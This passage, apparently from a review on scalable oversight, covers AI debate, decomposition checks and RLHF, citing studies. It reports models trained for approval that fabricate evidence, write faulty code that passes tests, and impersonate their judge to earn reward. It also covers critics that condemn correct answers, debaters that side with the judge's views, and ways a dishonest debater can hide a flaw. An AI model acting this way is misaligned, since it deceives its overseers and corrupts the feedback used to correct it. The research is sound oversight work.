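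Other participants read debates on the question they had to answer, before discussing it with people or AI models. Including the answers they gave before those discussions brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The larger sample makes it much less likely that debate's benefit was due to chance.

A published excerpt suggests that debate can help some people by reminding them of relevant knowledge they already have, more than by supplying knowledge they lack. The question was whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only supported research into them. The system defending the true statement named Concorde, said it entered service in 1976 and described a ban on supersonic flights over American territory. Its opponent insisted that nobody could ban something that didn't functionally exist. Anyone who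 had heard of Concorde could now see which side was wrong, even if they hadn't thought of it when they first read the question.

The results on related questions are weaker than Carro and colleagues' wording suggests. For example, participants who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on such related questions was 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues nevertheless write that debate's benefit transfers to related questions, partly because accuracy was almost the same as in the group that answered the question under debate. But the uncertainty range for the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the two groups could differ considerably. It is still unclear whether people learned something general about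 the topic.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists verified them. The questions were also simple in structure, so they tested the effect of missing facts more than the ability to follow a difficult technical argument.

### What a judge who is right 58% of the time is worth

An accuracy of 57.6% is much too low to justify relying on a single judge's verdict. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a second system argues against each one. If the judge is right 57.6% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the hit rate is 57.6%, the false-alarm rate is 42.4%, and d′ is about 0.4. The judge would reject 29 of the 50 false claims and 403 of the 950 true ones, so only about 7% of the rejections would be correct. Someone who followed the judge would be correct 576 times, compared with 950 times for someone who believed the AI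 system without checking.

Such a judge is more useful when both answers are about equally likely to be true, because a default choice would then be right only about half the time. The judge would still be wrong more than four times in ten.

Judges' confidence gives some indication of which verdicts to trust. Among people in Carro's study who had read debates, those who rated their final confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the judges. An overseer could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, but one in four of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

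Confidence is a worse guide to accuracy after consultancy. People who had questioned a consultant became 16 points more confident on average, but no more accurate. Feeling surer of an answer after a long conversation with one chatbot is therefore not a sign that a person has checked it.

### Judges who already hold a view

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. Rahman and colleagues tested this with claims about COVID-19, recruiting 34 people whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. GPT-4o argued both sides of a claim in 448 debates and defended an assigned answer in 448 consultancies, with access to reference sources in both.

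Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The gain from debate was about seven points for both sceptics and people with mainstream views. Consultancy also helped sceptics somewhat, and debate's five-point advantage over consultancy in that group could be due to chance. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%, giving debate a clear 15-point advantage.

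Holding a correct general view did not make people good at judging particular claims. For example, one true claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. Someone who firmly believes in masks might reject it because it sounds like an argument against masks.

The consultancies also show how easily one persuasive adviser can mislead people who start out right. In the 140 sessions where a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had the correct one, the judge abandoned the correct answer about half the time. True arguments were more persuasive, winning over about three-quarters of the judges who had disagreed with the consultant.

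The two methods can be compared by treating each session as a check on one AI system's answer. The consultancy figures below combine all the sessions, whether the consultant was right or wrong. The debate figures are based on the assumption that judges do equally well whichever side is right.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 37% | 16% | 0.7 |
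| Debate | 70% | 30% | 1.1 |

Debate made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also much more inclined to reject answers. Which method gives better decisions depends on how often the AI system is right. Debate was better in the experiment, where the system was right half the time. If the same rates held for a system that was right 95% of the time, people would reach the right answer in about 82% of cases with consultancy and 70% with debate. The two methods would do equally well with a system that was right about 70% of the time.

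Debate can still be useful with good models. If an undetected false claim would do much more harm than a needless check, an overseer might accept many false alarms to catch 70% of fabrications instead of 37%. Judges who knew that the original answer came from a reliable system might also reject fewer right answers than these judges, who had no reason to favour either side. But the usual finding that debate beats consultancy comes from experiments in which half of all advice is wrong, so it doesn't necessarily apply to everyday use.

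### When the judge is an AI model

Human judges are slow, so developers would like weaker AI models to judge most debates. Elasky and colleagues studied when this works, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles that a computer can mark. A stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. Unlike in most experiments, neither copy had to defend anything it judged false.

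In three of the five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The score rose mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference.

Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, because the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches what happened to people who read an AI checker's verdict.

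Almost all the benefit of Elasky's method came from the critic's opening statement, which could be an input that makes a program fail. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. The method is therefore closer to a single good criticism than to a debate that reveals the truth through repeated challenges.

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge their debates on science, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so the debates could add little information and could lower their accuracy.

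The paper's title contrasts people, who corrected their judgments, with weaker AI models, which did not. But Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than people, even after its accuracy fell and theirs rose. An organisation that wanted correct verdicts on these questions would have done better to ask the model than a person. This advantage might disappear on questions where neither the model nor the person knows the answer in advance.

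### Would a jury do better?

Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges might do better than one, and that better judges' votes could count for more. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues tested both ideas by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes in proportion to each person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy in the human experiments.

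The majority result is about what we would expect if people made their mistakes independently. Three people who are each right 59% of the time would then reach a correct majority about 63% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a jury would need about 55 members to be right 90% of the time, which would make every verdict expensive.

Larger juries may not help even that much, because people who read the same misleading argument tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 70% of people judge correctly in six debates out of ten, but only 40% do in the other four, where a clever falsehood fools most people. A single judge would be right 58% of the time on average. Adding jurors would make the majority more consistently right in the six debates and more consistently wrong in the four, so a very large jury would be right 60% of the time.

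*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines such errors. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A debater could win by finding an argument that most people misjudge in the same way. The danger is greater when verdicts are used to train models, because a few wrong verdicts can cause many more errors in what the models learn, as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves.

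Diversity would help only if different arguments fooled different jurors. In the debate about coke, fifty jurors who know nothing about fuels might do worse than five that include a metallurgist, provided the other four recognise who knows the subject. Carro weighted votes by people's own confidence as a substitute for such knowledge.

Letting jurors discuss a debate did not make their verdicts more accurate. In Carro's study, 127 jurors talked in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their confidence rose by five points.

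Discussion among AI judges helped only when the judges differed. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven and instructed some members to start from a false view of the topic. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models and personas, correct minorities gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and incorrect minorities switched to the right one 27.8% of the time. Because the researchers varied models and personas together, we can't tell which made the difference.

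### When AI systems persuade better than experts

It may seem reckless to let AI systems argue before a judge who doesn't know the subject, because they can be very persuasive. In the first study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change British participants' opinions on policy issues in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did. In another study in the paper, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

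The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than human debaters who had since received coaching.

These were one-sided conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They also concerned policies with no agreed correct answer, so they don't show how easily AI systems can persuade people of falsehoods. The results apply most clearly to anyone who relies on a single chatbot, and they fit the earlier finding that a consultant arguing for a false answer could persuade about half of the people who had been right.

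Both sides in a debate have the same persuasive skill, so the result depends on whether arguing for the truth gives one of them an advantage. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But their debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, which gave the honest side evidence for its case. When neither side can produce evidence that the judge understands, greater skill may help the dishonest side just as much.

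The balance would also fail if one debater were much stronger than the other. For example, a hospital might have a human specialist argue against an AI system's diagnosis because that seems safer than using a second AI system. If Hackenburg's results carry over, the specialist could be right and still lose a text debate, because the AI system would raise more points than a person has time to answer. A strict word limit for both sides would probably help. Carro's limit of 100 words per round may have protected the judges from this imbalance as well as keeping their attention.

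Knowing the subject offers limited protection against AI persuasion. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Most of these experiments assign one debater to the truth and the other to a falsehood. In the original proposal, the systems choose which answer to defend, and they may not choose the one they think is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* let models pick a side on subjective questions. They were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which is encouraging if their beliefs are mostly accurate. But given the choice, they tended to take the side that matched the judge's views instead of their own. If both debaters did this, they would defend the same answer and the judge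 would hear no argument against it.

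## Can splitting a task into small checks make expertise unnecessary?

The judge in the debate about prime numbers only had to check one number and some simple sums. Decomposition applies this idea more widely by splitting a task or an argument into parts small enough for a less knowledgeable overseer to check.

Suppose a steelworks needs 2,480 million Btu of heat a day for a process and asks an AI system how much coke to burn. The system answers 100 short tons. An overseer can split that answer into claims, and each claim into a source and an inference from that source.

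| Claim | Source | Inference | Can a non-expert check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process needs 2,480 million Btu a day | The plant's records | The record is for this process | Yes |
| Coke gives off 24.8 million Btu per short ton | An energy table | This row is for coke made from coal | The number, yes; the choice of row takes some knowledge of fuels |
| 2,480 ÷ 24.8 = 100 | None needed | Arithmetic | Yes |
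| 100 short tons a day are enough | The claims above | All the heat reaches the process | No |

A clerk could confirm every number in the table and still approve a bad answer, because none of the claims covers heat lost up the chimney. If a fifth of the heat escapes that way, the process needs 125 short tons. An engineer would ask about that loss.

### From transit systems to novels

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed decomposition as a way to train AI systems on tasks that nobody can judge directly. One of their examples is comparing two designs for a city's public transport, where the real results take a decade to appear. Their method, iterated amplification, works as follows:

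1. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, such as what each design would cost and how often it would break down.
2. Copies of an AI system answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the hard question.
4. Developers train the AI system to give such combined answers directly.
5. The person starts again with the improved system, which can now help with harder questions.

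The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy working alone. Christiano and colleagues tested it only on artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program split the tasks. They acknowledge that these tests don't show whether people can split real tasks.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-3 summarise short passages of a novel, then summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The people who gave feedback compared each summary only with the text the model had just summarised, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu's team estimated that feedback from people who had read it would cost more than 50 times as much per example.

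To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but their average score was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because errors from every stage accumulated.

Splitting the task caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A checker who saw only the same passage could easily have made the same mistake.

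### Checking one claim at a time

Splitting a text into single facts and comparing each with evidence is now a standard way for programs to check it. *LLMpedia* (2026) traces the method to FActScore, a 2023 program. *LLMpedia*'s own checker extracts up to ten claims from an article and searches for evidence using only the article's subject, so the article's wording can't influence the results. The AI rater that Jain's team paired with human raters also began by splitting sentences into claims.

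Models are good at splitting answers into separate claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, though 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

It is less certain that splitting leads to better verdicts. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours about breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims. About 20% of the rumours were false, but only 8% of the smaller claims were, so most parts of a false rumour were usually true. Splitting helped a model judge the rumours only when each smaller claim came with its own relevant passages, picked out by hand. When the model got the same full set of articles with every claim, splitting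 didn't help and often made its verdicts worse.

There is also no single best size for the parts. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), different AI checkers are most confident with claims of different sizes, and *CREDENCE* (2026) cites evidence that splitting too finely can harm fact-checking.

### The arithmetic of many small checks

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. A checker who looks at the wrong step spots the flaw 80% of the time. If the checker examines ten steps at random, the wrong step is among them 10% of the time, so the chance of catching the flaw is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. If someone who knows where the flaw is points the checker to it, the chance is 80%.

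The checker could instead examine all 100 steps, but false alarms then become the main problem. If the checks are independent, a sound argument gets through all 100 without a false alarm only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). The table shows the results when a single objection is enough to reject an argument.

| Steps examined | Flawed arguments rejected | Sound arguments rejected |
|---|---|---|
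| Ten at random | 45% | 40% |
| All 100 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| One, chosen by an opponent who can find any flaw | 80% | 5% |

Checking ten random steps barely distinguishes flawed arguments from sound ones, and checking every step rejects nearly all of both. For 90% of sound 100-step arguments to pass a full check, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% per step. The 5% in the bottom row is also optimistic, because an opponent faced with a sound argument would point to the step that looked worst.

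The figures for several checks would be less extreme if false alarms clustered, for instance because one badly worded step confused everybody. An organisation could also send the flagged steps to an expert instead of rejecting the argument. The expert would then read about six steps instead of 100, and the flaw would be among them 80% of the time. Decomposition would then save most of the expert's time, but the organisation would still need an expert.

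### A flaw that nobody can find

Small checks work best, then, when someone can point to the flawed step. In a debate, the opponent has to do this, but Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make it impossible. In what they call the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters know that an argument is wrong, but neither can say which step fails.

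Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime. But to say which half of the claim is false, they would have to find a factor, and a widely used form of encryption relies on that being practically impossible.

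The honest debater can only reply that one of the two steps must be wrong. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works. Whichever step the judge examines will be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in a proof. They worried more about the physics questions in their debates between people. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true, then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the error is somewhere in a large tree of plausible claims, and the team found no easy way to locate it without looking at every claim.

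A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to prove it in steps a layperson could check. A radiologist may recognise a harmless shadow because it resembles hundreds of others, and no short list of steps would convey that experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that an AI system's reasoning may be short, while a version that people could judge would be too long to write out.

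### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by dropping the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few claims. Another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the claims, separately and together. The prover then picks a claim, marks the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. This repeats until a person can judge what is left. The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the error and loses points if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

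Suppose a dishonest prover splits an argument into four claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator can state that exactly one claim is false, so the argument certainly fails, while giving each claim a 75% chance of being true. If the prover argues that 75% is too low for one of the claims, it gains 25 points in the three cases out of four where that claim is true and loses 75 points in the other. Its average gain is zero, so it does not benefit from hiding the flaw.

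If all four claims are true and the prover knows it, the prover gains 25 points every time, so an estimator that invents doubts about a sound argument loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can compete successfully against a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power, even when the prover hides the flaw in its argument. They also prove that an honest prover wins, under the further assumptions that it can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up and that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts make little difference to the conclusion.

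Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of arguing that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do. This argument is stable because, if each supporting study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is much less stable. If exactly one step is always wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the 100, each step has only a 1% chance of error but the chain is certain to fail. The protocol may reject a correct answer that has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind.

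The estimator also needs so much more computation as the number of claims per split grows that this number has to stay small. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. Most importantly for non-experts, the proof treats the person's judgment of the final small claim as correct by definition.

A person can sometimes do a small check without expertise in the whole task. In one of the paper's examples, an argument about a large change to a program comes down to which version of a software library is in use, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code. The clerk's judgment would be less reliable if the coke debate came down to which row of the energy table to read.

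### Allowing for human mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* does allow for mistakes by the person. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person, who accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks. The guarantee against accepting false claims depends on two limits:

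- how often a check passes a false claim even when the person carries it out correctly, written q
- how often the person carries out the check wrongly, written here as e

The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most 1 − (1 − e)(1 − q).

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies this to a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. If one requirement fails and the organiser checks one at random, the check misses the problem 99% of the time. If the organiser also makes a mistake in 10% of checks, a bad schedule could pass each check 99.1% of the time and 20 checks in a row 83% of the time. The organiser would need more than 300 passed checks to bring that chance below 5%. Checking every requirement once would take 100 checks and find the problem 90% of the time.

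Random checks are much more useful when an error anywhere affects most of them. For example, a known method checks the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) by comparing random combinations of the entries, and each comparison exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In a worked example, five such checks would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Someone redoing the whole multiplication by hand would accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, because people make slips in long calculations.

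However, the figures for people's reliability in this example are assumptions. If the full calculation were only half as demanding, checking it all at once would work about as well as the five checks. In the paper's model, expertise also makes people more reliable on large checks, so splitting helps people with less expertise the most.

The paper reports simulations, but no experiments with people. In the simulations, a weaker model questioned a stronger one about an answer and its supporting claims. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions discussed in the section on search, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Although Haiku could ask about any part of an argument, it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the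 harder questions.

### Non-experts who saw one step each

Very few experiments have tested whether people can check an argument in pieces. In the main one, the research organisation Ought (2020) had one person read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. That person then built a case for the claim, true or false, from smaller claims and short quotations. A second person who had read the review added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge then saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim failed.

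Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. Judges who saw a claim without evidence did no better than chance. When judges saw the smaller claims and quotations, the best rule for combining their judgments rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones, for an accuracy of 69% and a d′ of about 1.5.

That result is fragile, because Ought chose the rule after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, the method passed nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, for a d′ of only about 0.4. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. No group read the whole case at once, so the experiment can't show whether splitting helped or hurt. Judging a film review also takes no special knowledge, so the judges lacked access to the text rather than the expertise to understand it.

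*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested a milder form of splitting on medicine, a subject where expertise matters. In the experiment, 192 people saw eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw each answer as a main claim surrounded by points for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. These people used web searches and the provided links to check answers less than people who saw no scores, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. Breaking an answer into parts may have made it look already checked.

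### Errors that no single part contains

Ought's researchers found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Neither point showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opponent could reply only with quotations, which can't directly show that evidence is missing.

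Missing context causes a similar problem. Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was spread across the review. Wu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in novels, where small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even though together they form a main theme.

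Programs that check one claim at a time also score only the claims an answer makes, so an answer that leaves out something important can still get a perfect score.

One remedy is to let debaters also dispute whether the smaller claims together support the answer, as Barnes and Christiano do. But judging that dispute takes the same broad knowledge the judge lacked to begin with.

Another remedy is to list in advance every requirement an answer must meet. This works for the conference schedule because every conflict breaks a requirement on the list. An engineer could write a similar list for fuel calculations, including a line about heat lost up the chimney, and the clerk could check that line as easily as the others. The clerk would still miss any problem the engineer had not thought to include.

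## What follows for training and evaluating AI systems that know more than their overseers?

When a clerk approves a bad fuel calculation, one steelworks runs short of coke. When a rater approves a bad answer while a company is training a model, the approval can affect what the model tells everyone who uses it afterwards. A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works as follows:

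1. The model answers many questions, and people rate or compare the answers.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings.
3. The company repeatedly adjusts the first model so that it becomes more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Raters' random slips largely cancel out over thousands of ratings. But when most raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it, and the adjustments in step 3 then favour answers that exploit it.

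### When fabricating earns more than admitting ignorance

Suppose a model can't answer a question, and raters approve an honest "I don't know" only 30% of the time because it is unhelpful. In the worked example at the start, the novice flagged 40% of fabrications and the expert flagged 80%, so the novice approves 60% of them and the expert approves 20%.

| The model's response | Novice approves | Expert approves |
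|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 30% | 30% |
| A fabrication | 60% | 20% |
| A correct answer | 80% | 90% |

When the novice rates answers, a fabrication gets twice as much approval as an admission of ignorance, so training makes the model fabricate more. When the expert rates them, a fabrication gets a third less approval than an admission of ignorance, so training makes the model admit ignorance. The novice's ratings still have some value because they favour correct answers where the model knows them, but they do harm on questions the model can't answer.

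Adding a few experts to a panel of novices would not fix this. The average approval of fabrications falls below 30% only when experts supply more than three-quarters of the ratings.

Even the expert's ratings can encourage guessing if the model has some idea of the answer. A guess with probability p of being right gets an average approval of 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), which exceeds the 0.3 for "I don't know" once p is above about 14%. A model that is 20% sure would therefore get more approval by guessing, although four out of five such guesses would be false. If the expert approved "I don't know" 60% of the time, guessing would get more approval only when p was above about 57%. The same change would not help with the novice, who approves at least 60% of guesses however poor they are.

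### An experiment on training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes errors harder to catch. The study used two small models, now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs. People judged outputs from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it.

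The team trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes between chatbots' answers.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
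| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved on either task, but a company that measured progress by approval would have seen a gain of 6 to 14 points. In the first reading experiment, people ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while those from before training typically failed the first.

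Wen's team did not compare evaluators of different ability, so the experiment can't show whether specialists would have been harder to mislead. However, when the team rewarded a model for actual correctness, it did improve, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

### How much of the effect was real?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading experiments. The software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. A model trained under these conditions can still learn to sound right, even though it can't learn which answers are correct.

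Chandna's team re-ran one of the reading experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. In their summary, they attribute the entire original problem to the missing text, but one of their own tests contradicts this. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. So the change of model, or of how they prompted it, must also have mattered.

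They did not repeat the human evaluations or re-run the other two experiments. The programming result looks more reliable. The software truncated about a third of the programming problems, but *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, says its authors would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in programming.

In that version, Wen's team replies that popular training software often cuts text, and that hiding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long document. This is a fair description of some raters, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard RLHF. The reading experiments are better evidence about the worked example, where the model doesn't know the answer and the rater can't check it. They provide little evidence of how large the effect is when the model could have learned the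 right answer.

### Paying a critic to find the errors

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. It can arise simply from selecting answers that please a judge. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to 20 solutions to each of ten coding problems and kept the one an AI judge rated highest. As the number of solutions grew, the selected ones persuaded the judge more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, although ten problems is a very small sample.

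A critic could help most by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward. In the three model pairings where debate helped, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and left mistaken rejections roughly unchanged. But Elasky and colleagues tested only the judge's verdicts and did not train a model on them.

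Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train on such verdicts. (RLAIF is RLHF with ratings from an AI system instead of people.) A model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, a critic read the solution before the judge did and earned the remaining share. If six of eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

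Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, it was doing so about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver by checking its answers against a key. The gain in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because a company with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

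Reward hacking may spread so easily partly because a judge has the same weakness on every question. A trick that fools the judge once may work everywhere, while a model has to learn different mathematics for different problems. Kenton's team saw signs of this when they trained on a fifth of the problems. The ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them.

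They also had the solver write short numbered steps to make solutions easier to check. This resembles the decomposition methods described above, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than it did without the steps.

### When the critic fools the judge

Training on debate can also teach the critic to mislead. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long text. Limiting objections to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it received more reward for attacking them.

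Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw this problem in a similar experiment. Their critic learned to condemn solutions whether they were right or wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising, and with a weak judge it rose further than in training without a critic. This fits Elasky's argument that mistaken rejections do less harm, but the published results come from only one run of each method.

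*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) measured whether trained debaters helped the judge. The 2026 experiments also measure whether the solver's own answers improve, which matters more if users will later see the answers without any debate.

A stronger AI system may also detect an error but fail to convince the weaker judge overseeing it. Kenton's team trained a critic with the answer key, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

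All of these training experiments used AI judges, and debate has helped people and weaker AI models to different degrees. The experiments also used mathematics problems or reading questions with known answers, so researchers could measure accuracy. For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether the benefits extend to subjects with no answer key.

### How researchers test oversight

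The first sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts oversee a model and specialists mark their decisions, had encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable model while answering exam-style questions on many subjects and timed questions about long texts. They did substantially better than both the model alone and people without help.

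This shows that people did more than copy the model, since copying would only have matched its score. But outscoring both the model and unaided people is easier than matching specialists. The method also needs questions that specialists can answer and the model can't, and these have become scarcer as models have caught up with specialists.

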